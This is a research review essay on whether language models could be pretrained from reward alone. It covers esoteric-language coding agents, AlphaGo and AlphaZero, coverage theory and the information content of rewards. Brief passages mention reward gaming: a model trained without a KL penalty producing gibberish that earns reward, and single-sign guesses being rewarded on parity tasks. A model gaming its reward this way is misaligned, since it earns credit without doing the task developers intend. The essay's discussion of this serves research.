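| One answer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Up to five attempts with interpreter feedback | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Agent with tools and unlimited test runs | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved 80% of the problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. The strongest agents often avoided writing these languages directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote a Python program that generated the code and used named variables to keep track of the memory cells. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. Without being told to, it then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed all six tests.

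When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29. Weaker agents did not benefit from a written description of the strategy. With a small library of Python functions for generating code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved problems to 64, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7.

Han and colleagues could point out that the agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, and that the agents' scores fell sharply when they could not use Python. But human programmers use the same strategy when they write a compiler, and finding it without instructions is itself a kind of transfer. All these agents came from the standard pipeline, so the near-zero scores for single answers were not a permanent limit on what that pipeline can produce. Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models'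 training data, so they do not claim that the languages were new to the models.

Testing models on a practical language helps check whether deliberate awkwardness is the main difficulty. One such language is FORM, which physicists use for long symbolic calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, without documentation, none of the tested models wrote a valid program for any of 100 FORM tasks. On another set, made up of self-contained problems closer to ordinary symbolic programming, the best model completed 46.9%. The complete failure on the first set mostly indicates that the models did not know the syntax. Han and colleagues had removed that difficulty, at least in principle, by putting the rules in the prompt.

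### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Han and colleagues expect reward-based pretraining to work better mainly because of the history of DeepMind's Go programs. The first, AlphaGo, was trained much like today's language models. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against itself. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. During a match, the program used its networks to guide a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

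In that design, the network improved by reinforcement learning was the stronger player on its own, but the search worked better with the network that had only imitated people, so reward did not fully replace imitation. Silver and Huang's team suggested that human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Korbak and colleagues later described the same loss of variety in language models.

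The next program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules of Go and no human games (Silver et al., 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*). It started from completely random play and, after three days of training (Axios, 2017, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*), won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the world champion (DeepMind, 2017). In a commentary accompanying the paper, the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that programs based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

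AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. In each position, the program explored continuations and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then changed the network to predict the search's move and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. AlphaZero later used nearly the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi.

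AlphaGo Zero also had a different network and training method, so the 100–0 result does not measure the effect of the human games. DeepMind made two closer comparisons. In the first, it trained a copy of the new network to imitate human moves. This copy predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. In the second, a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master had the same network design and learning method but had started from human games. It also used hand-designed inputs, so even this match did not isolate the effect of starting from human games.

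Go also has features that help a program learn from scratch. Every game has a winner, so even random play produces a useful score. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. The rules are exact, so the program can try thousands of continuations and see where each leads. Writing an essay or a legal argument has none of these features, although solving mathematics problems with checkable answers comes closer.

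### The small-board experiment

Because AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in several ways, Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a 9×9 Go board, much smaller than the usual 19×19. One agent started from random weights and learned from reward. The other learned first from human games and then from reward. During the reward stage, the second agent was trained with a KL penalty, as many language models are.

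The reward-only agent won all its games against an agent that had only imitated people. Against agents trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, it won 66% of games when the penalty coefficient was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that supervised pretraining restricted what the later reinforcement learning could explore.

The results support a narrower conclusion. Only the agents that started from human games were trained with the penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the games from the effect of the penalty. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength in Go and chess, a 92% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 424 points and a 66% win rate to about 115. Reducing the penalty's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore removed nearly three quarters of the gap. Training an agent on human games and then without any penalty would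 have shown how much of the remaining gap came from the games, but the paper reports no such agent.

Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same optimal play. They kept it to reproduce the conditions of language-model training, where they consider reinforcement learning without a penalty generally infeasible. When another model judges the outputs, there is a real danger that a model trained without the penalty will learn to produce gibberish that earns reward. But *AgentMath* and Wu, Wang and colleagues trained models successfully in mathematics without it. The penalty that handicapped the pretrained Go agents is therefore optional for tasks whose answers a fixed rule can check.

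Han and colleagues' appendix also does not establish that the two agents had equal amounts of reinforcement learning, because it gives a training budget for the agent that started from human games but no corresponding budget for the reward-only agent. They first trained the network with ten passes through 80,824 professional games, which averaged 47.6 moves. The reward stage then had 200 rounds of 102,400 games each, about 20 million games in total, with 32 simulated continuations for every move. This took about 14 days on four A100 processors.

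### Games in which human data helped

Researchers working on games other than Go have often found human data harder to replace. StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, has far more possible actions at each moment than Go, and players cannot see most of what their opponents are doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained their program AlphaStar on recordings of human games. AlphaStar then improved by playing against a large group of other agents and ended up ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

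Throughout AlphaStar's reinforcement learning, a KL penalty also discouraged it from moving away from the network trained to imitate people. Han and colleagues blame the same kind of penalty for limiting their pretrained Go agents. In StarCraft, it kept the program trying sensible strategies that random exploration would hardly ever have found. Agents trained without any human data were far weaker.

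Learning from human examples first can also help, as it did in Minecraft. Players gather materials and build tools from them, and making a diamond pickaxe requires a long series of steps in order. In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained one network to infer which keys and mouse movements players had used in about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network to imitate those actions. After reinforcement learning, the second network could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe. A network that began the same reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward.

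A program called DreamerV3 then collected diamonds without any human recordings (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025). It learned to predict how the game would respond to its actions, and practised on those predictions as well as in the game. It also received a reward for each milestone towards the diamond, so it could start learning before it had completed the whole sequence. A better algorithm and more frequent rewards replaced human examples on a task where learning from scratch had recently looked hopeless. The two achievements are not identical, because making the pickaxe requires further steps after finding diamonds.

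The board game Diplomacy raises a problem that better exploration does not solve. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and nobody can win without some cooperation. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned a version without talking entirely by playing against itself. The agent was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game its strategy did not fit with those of agents that had learned from human data. Unlike in a game like Go, where the best strategy for one side holds up against any opponent, a good strategy in Diplomacy depends on how the other players cooperate, and copies of the same program may settle on conventions that people do not share.

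Bakhtin and colleagues later trained agents with a penalty for moving away from human-like play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of these agents scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games. The penalty made the agents better at working with people, even though it ruled out some strategies.

Like Diplomacy, language relies on conventions, including the meanings of words. A model practising on its own cannot discover that English speakers call a certain animal a dog, so a system that has to communicate with people needs some contact with human language. The Go results are more relevant to the steps a model uses to solve a mathematics problem, because a correct method works regardless of what anyone else does.

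### The wider debate about learning from experience

David Silver, who led AlphaGo and later founded Ineffable Intelligence, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used most of the high-quality human text and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They expect future agents to learn from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as an exam result or a change in heart rate. Such agents might also find ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language.

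Silver and Sutton's argument overlaps with Han and colleagues' but doesn't require training to begin without text. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. They report that it began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and that reinforcement learning then generated another 100 million. Learning from experience succeeded here after a human starting point, so the example supports spending much more effort on the reward stage but doesn't show that developers should skip the earlier one.

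Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, defended text pretraining in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Evolution has prepared animals' brains before birth, so a young zebra can run soon after it is born, but a network with random weights has no such preparation. Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning that text prediction is an imperfect but practical way to give a network a useful starting point. He also criticized reinforcement learning because the usual methods credit every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes.

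Like Han and colleagues, Karpathy thinks that language models memorise too much and that researchers should look for ways to remove some of that knowledge while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core". But he disagrees with them about how to obtain such a core, since he regards text as a good way to start developing one.

### Can reasoning be separated from knowledge?

Han and colleagues want to separate reasoning from factual knowledge at the outset. A reasoning network would see only a small amount of text at a time, and a large external memory would hold facts. The network would learn when to read from the memory, what to look for and what to write back. They suggest training these decisions by reinforcement learning, because earlier networks with built-in memories were often unstable when trained by passing gradients through many memory operations.

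The short context is meant to make surface patterns harder to exploit, since a model can find fewer accidental connections among a few tokens than among thousands. Han and colleagues point out that people also have a small working memory and cope by grouping related information, and that models with long contexts often overlook material in the middle. Many existing systems retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, but they usually follow a fixed search method and still rely on the model to reason over a long text.

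They discuss the objection that reasoning and knowledge may be inseparable. They give the example of a man who finds his coffee unbearably hot and pours it into another cup. Most people would expect a porcelain cup, not a metal one. They might work this out from the fact that metal conducts heat, or they might remember which cups people use for coffee, and we can't tell which from their answer. Separating reasoning from knowledge could also be wasteful, since anyone who solves the same problem every day is better off remembering the solution.

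Han and colleagues reply that they do not object to storing the results of reasoning as knowledge. They want a model to be able to separate reasoning from knowledge when necessary, so that it can apply a method where its memories do not help. This aim is reasonable and does not depend on a sharp boundary between the two, but it may not require reward-based pretraining or the external memory. They provide pseudocode for the memory design but no experiment with it, and the coding agents that wrote Python generators for Brainfuck achieved some of this flexibility with ordinary pretraining, a file system and an interpreter.

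## Can a language model learn from reward alone, starting from random weights?

A model learns from reward only if some of its outputs receive more reward than others, and nearly everything a language model with random weights produces receives none. Theoretical work from 2025 suggests that this is a severe obstacle in natural language. Han and colleagues propose avoiding it by starting with tasks so simple that random attempts sometimes succeed. Later experiments have tested parts of this proposal, but none of those described below used reward to train a model from random weights on such tasks.

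### The exploration problem in numbers

With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, an untrained model produces a particular five-token answer about once in 40,000⁵ (about 10²³) attempts. At a billion attempts per second, that would take about 3 million years on average.

The model does not improve until a rollout succeeds, because a GRPO group in which every rollout scores 0 has a gradient of zero. The table shows how often a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success.

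| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Groups of eight with a success | Groups needed for one success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 2 |
| 2% | 15% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10²³ | practically none | about 10²² |

If a pretrained model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of its groups are wasted because they contain no correct solution. Developers can compensate with larger groups, since a group of 64 rollouts would include at least one success 73% of the time. But no practical group size would be large enough if the odds of success were 1 in 10²³.

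A random model is more likely to earn reward when the scoring rule accepts many outputs, as in the egg problem. If "84" is a single token, the model has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of producing it at any given position, so reward training might eventually teach it to print 84 after that prompt. But the model would not have learned to multiply, because the tokens before the answer would still be random. Training can reinforce a method only if some rollouts contain its steps, and a random model is much less likely to produce a sequence of correct steps than an answer because the sequence is much longer.

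### Learning from rare worked solutions

Tsilivis and colleagues explain how reward can build on worked solutions that are rare in the training data. Their task of multiplying +1s and −1s is known as parity, because the result depends only on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Changing any one number changes the result, so a model that has seen all but one of the numbers still has no information about the answer. Researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn to give the result directly. Working it out step by step is easy, since each step needs only the previous product and the next number.

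In one experiment, the lists had 50 numbers and a quarter of the training examples included the intermediate products. After about 13 million examples of next-token training, the model's most likely answers were still no better than chance. GRPO, with a reward only for the final answer, then raised accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction of that number of examples. On lists of 11 or 12 numbers, next-token training alone eventually succeeded, so the obstacle on longer lists was the number of examples needed, not the size of the network.

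The theory uses a simpler model, a chain of linear predictors with one for each output position. Its inputs include the product of the latest token with each number in the list, so a single predictor can learn a single step. Let p be the share of training examples with worked solutions. The first theorem shows that when p is below ¾, next-token training needs only a number of updates polynomial in the list length and 1/p. The resulting model gives a long, correct answer with probability close to p and a short, correct one with probability close to (1 − p)/2. If the model always picks the most likely token, it is right every time when p is above ⅓ and no better than chance when p is below ⅓.

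The threshold comes from the second token. Every worked solution starts with the first number in the list, and so do half of the short answers, by coincidence. Examples that start this way therefore make up p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2 of the data. Among them,

probability of continuing = 2p / (1 + p)

probability of stopping = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Stopping is more likely whenever 1 − p is greater than 2p, which means whenever p is below ⅓.

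The second theorem starts from such a model and applies STaR's rounds of sampling and filtering, with a reward that requires every step to be correct, which is stricter than the final-answer reward in the GRPO experiment. Because each round doubles the odds of a long solution, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. The computation in each round is polynomial in 1/p. The whole procedure therefore remains efficient if the share of worked solutions falls with, say, the inverse square of the list's length, but not if it halves with every number added to the list.

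For a model with random weights, the share of long solutions depends on chance instead of data. The task uses only three symbols: +1, −1 and a stop marker. A random model would write all 50 products correctly and then stop about once in 3⁵¹ (2 × 10²⁴) attempts. The first round of training would therefore need around 10²⁴ samples to find a single long solution to learn from, even though doubling the odds each round would in theory bring the share past one third in about 80 rounds.

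The experiments also showed that the reward stage depends on what the model has already learned in pretraining. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to GRPO too early in pretraining, the model's answers became longer but not always accurate. They also trained small networks to multiply numbers. A blind guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in 10¹⁰ attempts, yet in some settings where few examples included worked solutions, GRPO raised accuracy from about 0 to 100%. With seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in only 10% of examples, next-token training did not teach the step-by-step method in any of three runs, and the reward stage then failed too.

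These results assume that the training data already contains correct worked solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this a natural assumption about internet text, even for very hard problems, but Han and colleagues think written-out steps are far too scarce. The theorem shows that this disagreement matters a lot, because reward can amplify a method that appears once in a thousand texts much more easily than one that never appears.

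Other controlled studies also find that reward-based training depends on what a model has already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic reasoning problems and found that later training improved reasoning only when pretraining had taught the model the basic operations. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) includes an experiment that also started with a pretrained model, in this case one trained on worked solutions, and tested whether reward could teach it to solve problems with more steps.

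### Does efficient exploration need a good base model?

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study what a learning algorithm can achieve if it deliberately looks for informative answers instead of waiting for lucky ones. They measure the quality of the starting model by its coverage coefficient,

C = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y

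where π₀ is the starting model and π\* is the best policy under the KL penalty. C is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the starting model before a good one turned up by chance. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the starting model gave the best answer a probability of 0.01, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gave it 0.65, so the coefficient is 65.

Foster and colleagues separate the cost of scoring answers from the cost of generating them. An existing algorithm called XPO, which adds a bonus for exploring, needs only a modest number of scored answers even when the starting model's coverage is poor. In that sense, a good base model is not necessary. However, nobody knows how to run XPO efficiently, and the first theorem by Foster and colleagues shows that generating the answers is expensive for any algorithm in their framework. Such an algorithm can get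 answers only by sampling from the starting model or an adjusted version of it. On the hardest problems, it must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers or generate a number of samples proportional to at least

min { C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2) }

Here d is the number of features the model uses to describe an answer, and rewards differ by at most 1.

In the proof, the algorithm has to find one hidden answer to earn a high reward. It could adjust the model at random until that answer becomes likely, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. Otherwise, it has to draw about C answers from the starting model to find the hidden one.

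They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to these limits. It generates many answers from the starting model but scores an answer only when its features differ enough from those of answers already scored. It then uses the scores to estimate the reward of other answers. The number of scored answers does not depend on coverage, while the number of generated answers grows in proportion to C. Good coverage is therefore enough for efficient learning in this setting, and necessary in the worst case.

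Suppose a randomly initialized model is uniform over 10²³ five-token answers and only one earns a reward. If β is low enough that the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of one half, C is about 5 × 10²². The theorem guarantees a smaller minimum number of samples, because exp(1/(2β)) is only about 3 × 10¹¹. Learning one short answer to one prompt would still take hundreds of billions of samples.

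The theorem behind this calculation covers models that resemble a network in which only the last layer can change, but training from random weights changes every layer. The theorem also describes the worst case, in which other answers give no hint about the correct one. Real tasks can give such hints. If a learner could tell after each token whether its answer was correct so far, finding a five-token answer would take about 5 × 40,000 = 200,000 guesses instead of 10²³. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind, in which coverage of single tokens replaces coverage of whole answers, but it requires an extra assumption about the form of the optimal policy. The theory therefore does not rule out learning from scratch on tasks where partial progress is visible.

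### How text prediction provides coverage

If coverage is so important, the next question is how a model gets it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that next-token prediction provides it as a by-product. They define the coverage profile of a model π̂ relative to the data distribution π as

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, for an answer y drawn from the data

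This is the share of the data's answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so lower is better. For example, an answer with probability 0.5 in the data and 0.005 under the model has a ratio of 100, so it counts as missing at N = 50 but not at N = 200.

N corresponds to the number of answers generated in best-of-N sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this procedure to work. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

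The average log-probability of the text, the usual measure of pretraining, predicts coverage poorly. Suppose a coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses, and a model is trained on 100 tosses that all land tails. The model that fits this data best gives heads a probability of zero, so its KL divergence from the true distribution is infinite. But its coverage is nearly perfect, because the outcome it misses occurs only 0.1% of the time.

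A bound that uses only the KL divergence is therefore much too pessimistic. Under such a bound, keeping the failure rate to ε would take about exp(KL/ε) attempts. For a divergence of 5 over a whole answer and a failure rate of 10%, that is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ attempts. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues explains why models do much better in practice. Next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves the KL divergence, and the rate does not get worse with longer answers in the same way. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N coverage was the better predictor of pass@N.

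The theory assumes that the model can represent the data distribution and that the data includes good answers to the task with some minimum probability. If 10% of the data's answers are correct and the model misses a share ε of the data's answers at N/10, the failure rate with N attempts is about 10ε. If the data has no correct answers, the theorem gives no guarantee.

A model with random weights has almost no coverage of human text. It would miss nearly every five-token answer in the corpus unless N were close to 10²³. The theory thus explains precisely what text pretraining contributes, but it does not refute Han and colleagues, who care most about methods that people rarely or never wrote down. Next-token prediction does not guarantee coverage of those methods either, so their plan has to provide it another way.

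### An attempt with very little pretraining

In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues tried reward training on a model with little experience of language. They used a game based on how children learn by trying to make themselves understood. A "speaker" model summarises a passage. A "listener" model, already trained to answer questions and kept fixed, is given only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The speaker's reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one.

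The speaker was a T5-small network with about 60 million parameters and random initial weights. It first learned next-word prediction on 70 million tokens of web text, then alternated between next-word prediction and the game. The reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the model's output soon became nonsensical.

The reward was informative. When Stöpler and colleagues scrambled or deleted words in the passages, the listener's answers got gradually worse. The reward also gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the problem. The published version of T5, which had much more pretraining, did learn to get a higher reward in the same setup. Its summaries grew from about 50% to over 70% of the passage's length, since a longer summary gave the listener more information, but its grammar did not improve.

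Four failed runs of one small model are limited evidence. Stöpler and colleagues tuned their reinforcement-learning settings on the well-pretrained model, and those settings may not have suited the weaker one. But the experiment was easier than true reward-based pretraining, because next-word training came first and continued throughout. Its failure suggests that a little exposure to language may not be enough for a model to learn from reward, even when the reward changes smoothly.

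Missing rewards were not a problem in Meta's experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model reset to random weights, because the judge always chose a continuation for the model to learn from. At first, this mostly meant imitating rewritten human text.

### Starting with fewer tokens

Han and colleagues want the first synthetic tasks to teach what they call a reasoning prior, meaning general habits such as breaking a problem into parts or applying a rule given in the prompt. They suggest logic games with randomly generated rules, or data that shares some statistical features of language. In language, for instance, a few tokens are very common, most are rare, and related words tend to appear close together. Earlier research suggests that models become able to learn from examples in the prompt because of such features, not because of the meanings of words.

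On the parity task, a small vocabulary helps but is not enough. With three symbols, a random model would write a full solution for a list of five numbers about once in 729 attempts, but for 50 numbers only about once in 2 × 10²⁴. The tasks therefore have to start short and get longer gradually. If a model that has mastered lists of five receives a list of six, gets the first five products right and picks the last two symbols at random, it succeeds once in nine attempts, and 61% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. In Foster and colleagues' terms, each stage of the curriculum gives the model coverage of the next.

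Easy tasks also reward guessing. On parity problems, a model that outputs a single sign and stops is right half the time, so a rule that checks only the final answer will often reward it even though it did no reasoning. Designers would have to check the steps or choose problems whose answers are hard to guess.

The plan to keep the middle layers when the model moves to language resembles a long-standing practice in computer vision, where researchers keep a network's early layers and retrain the last ones for a new task.

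Han and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that this could work. First, many developers train models on code before or alongside ordinary text, and some studies found that this improves reasoning. However, these models learned code by next-token prediction rather than from rewards. Second, Zhong and Andreas (2024) showed that a transformer can learn modular arithmetic and balance parentheses when training adjusts only its embeddings and leaves its middle layers random. Han and colleagues infer that training the middle layers on rewards would produce even more useful circuits. But the result also suggests that some synthetic tasks depend very little on the middle layers, so a model could master them without learning anything worth transferring.

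Han and colleagues fear that training on text limits a model, and they acknowledge that narrow or badly designed tasks could do the same. They compare the search for good tasks to the early years of self-supervised learning in computer vision, when researchers tried many training tasks before finding ones that beat learning from labelled images.

### Tests of synthetic data before text

One test of this idea, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used next-token prediction instead of reward. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule for changing state based on their neighbours. The study used 12 × 12 grids with ten possible states per cell, and a small random neural network provided the rule for each sequence. The model received the grid's successive states as tokens and predicted the next token. Doing this well required inferring the hidden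 rule from the earlier states.

After training the model on 164 million of these tokens, the researchers kept all the weights except the input and output layers, much as Han and colleagues had proposed, and trained it on ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was usually 4–6% lower than that of a model trained only on text. It also reached the same perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, pass@32 rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, pass@4 rose more, from 25.9% to 36.5%.

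The most surprising finding was that automaton data worked better as a first stage than ordinary text, even when the text had ten times as many tokens. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt how general this advantage is. They reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity under the original conditions. When they changed the size of the random numbers in the initial token embeddings, both models improved, but the text-only model improved more, and the gap closed.

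Stern and colleagues also point out that earlier comparisons may have favoured synthetic data. When earlier studies used text for the first stage, they restarted the learning-rate schedule and cleared the optimiser's memory before continuing with more text. Stern and colleagues found that clearing the memory made the text-only model worse.

When total training compute was equal, models trained partly on synthetic data never predicted text better than models trained only on text. This held for automata, nested brackets, a task about looking up declared values, and computer code. It also held when only 100 million tokens of text were available and the text-only model trained on them repeatedly. The largest comparison used an 881-million-parameter model and 50 billion tokens. Synthetic data helped when it was added to the text training instead of replacing part of it and there were only 50 or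 100 million tokens of text, but this benefit was gone by 1 billion.

These results weaken the case for synthetic data as a first stage, but they do not directly test reward-based pretraining, because every model was trained on the synthetic data with next-token prediction. Han and colleagues could argue that this objective encourages shortcuts on synthetic data too. Still, their plan requires models to keep the skills they learn on synthetic tasks when they move to language, and Stern and colleagues found that models gradually lost what they had learned once text training began. Mixing the synthetic data into the text throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the model's predictions of text.

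It is also unclear which parts of the network to keep. In the automaton study, most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which move information between positions. The feed-forward layers, the other main component, transferred well only when the synthetic data suited the later text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different synthetic tasks created useful structure in different parts of the network. Keeping all the middle layers may therefore work only for some tasks.

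Reward-based training on synthetic tasks has improved performance on real ones, but in models already pretrained on text. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train such models on template-generated questions about a fictional world. The models then did better on real questions that require combining several facts, even though the training data shared no facts with the tests. This supports Han and colleagues' belief that reward can teach a skill separately from knowledge. It also shows that developers can do this after text pretraining, when the model already produces enough correct answers to learn from.

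## How much does a model learn from a given amount of computing?

Reward-based pretraining would take a lot of computing even on tasks that a random model sometimes solves. A model that learns from reward has to produce its own data during training instead of using an existing text corpus. Han and colleagues raise this objection themselves and warn that producing the data could become infeasible as models grow. The model also gets far less feedback for each token it processes, although researchers disagree about how much that matters.

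### The cost of generating the data

A model training on a web page can compute its predictions for all positions at once because every token is already available, but it has to generate a rollout one token at a time.

Counting arithmetic operations alone, learning from a rollout takes only about a third more computation than learning from a text of the same length. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* uses the common rule that training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6PT operations. Roughly a third of these go into predicting the tokens, and the rest into computing the gradient. Generating a rollout adds about 2PT operations for another round of prediction, which brings the total to about 8PT.

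In practice the gap is wider, because generation uses the hardware inefficiently. For each new token, the processors must read the model's weights from memory again, which can take longer than the arithmetic. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 80 processors per run, of which 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model.

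Scoring the rollouts can also take a lot of compute if another model does it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) therefore divides the compute used in reinforcement learning into three parts: generating rollouts, updating the model and computing rewards. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model allows fewer rollouts or updates.

### How many bits a reward carries

A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one reward is the binary entropy

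H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A rollout provides exactly 1 bit of information on average when the success rate p is 0.5. When p is one in a million, a success provides about 20 bits, but successes are so rare, and failures provide so little, that the average is about 0.00002 bits. Very easy problems also provide little information, with only 0.08 bits per rollout at a success rate of 99%.

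In supervised pretraining, the model is trained to predict every token. For a model with random weights and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, each token provides up to log₂ 40,000, or about 15.3, bits of information. A trained model can already predict much of the text, so each token provides less information. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) estimates the average at perhaps 3 bits. A 1,000-token passage would then provide about 3,000 bits.

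| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts needed for 3,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00002 | about 140 million |
| 2% | 0.14 | about 21,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 3,000 |

The comparison is only an illustration. The figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn from the data, and the model may retain much less. Many of the bits in the passage are also of little use, such as those that encode the author's choice between "big" and "large". On the other hand, the table does not account for the length of the rollouts, and a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes at least ten times as much computing to process as the passage.

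On most language tasks, a randomly initialized model would start with a success rate even lower than the one in the first row of the table. Han and colleagues' curriculum of simple tasks could keep the success rate near 50%, but with right-or-wrong rewards the model would still receive no more than one bit of information per rollout.

### Ord's estimate and the evidence from small updates

Ord's Oxford AIGI essay applies this argument to the reasoning models of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. A single right-or-wrong reward at the end therefore provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long programming tasks, Ord guesses that a rollout might take a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces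 the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

He warns against treating this factor as a measure of capability, since it compares only the most that a model could learn. He thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. He therefore expects the loss of information to make models less broad, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

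Researchers can test part of this argument by limiting how much of the model can change. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The rank sets the number of added weights. At rank 1, the lowest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable parameters.

An AI developer found that training a rank-1 adapter worked as well as training every weight in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The company had predicted this from the amount of information in the rewards. Each rollout's reward provides at most one bit, so about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each provide at most 320,000 bits, far fewer than the number of trainable parameters in the adapter. In supervised finetuning on larger datasets, the smaller adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

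This agreement supports the estimate but does not show how many bits the models absorbed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The same method gives an estimate of 5.3 million rollouts for its training, and therefore at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte.

Ord puts GPT-4's training text at about 10¹³ tokens, or roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits at 3 bits per token. At one bit per rollout, reward-based pretraining would need about 30 trillion rollouts to supply as many bits, more than five million times the number of rollouts R1-Zero had.

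But Han and colleagues want to store facts in an external memory, so their reasoning network would not have to learn everything that GPT-4 learned from its text. If learning general reasoning takes far fewer bits than learning facts about the world, the gap is much smaller. Nobody knows how many bits reasoning takes, and the network would still have to learn language at some point.

### Why a few bits can be enough

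Reinforcement learning works faster in practice than the count of bits seems to allow. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post replying to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, notes that a model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within hundreds or thousands of training steps. Sometimes ten steps bring a clear gain, which almost never happens in pretraining.

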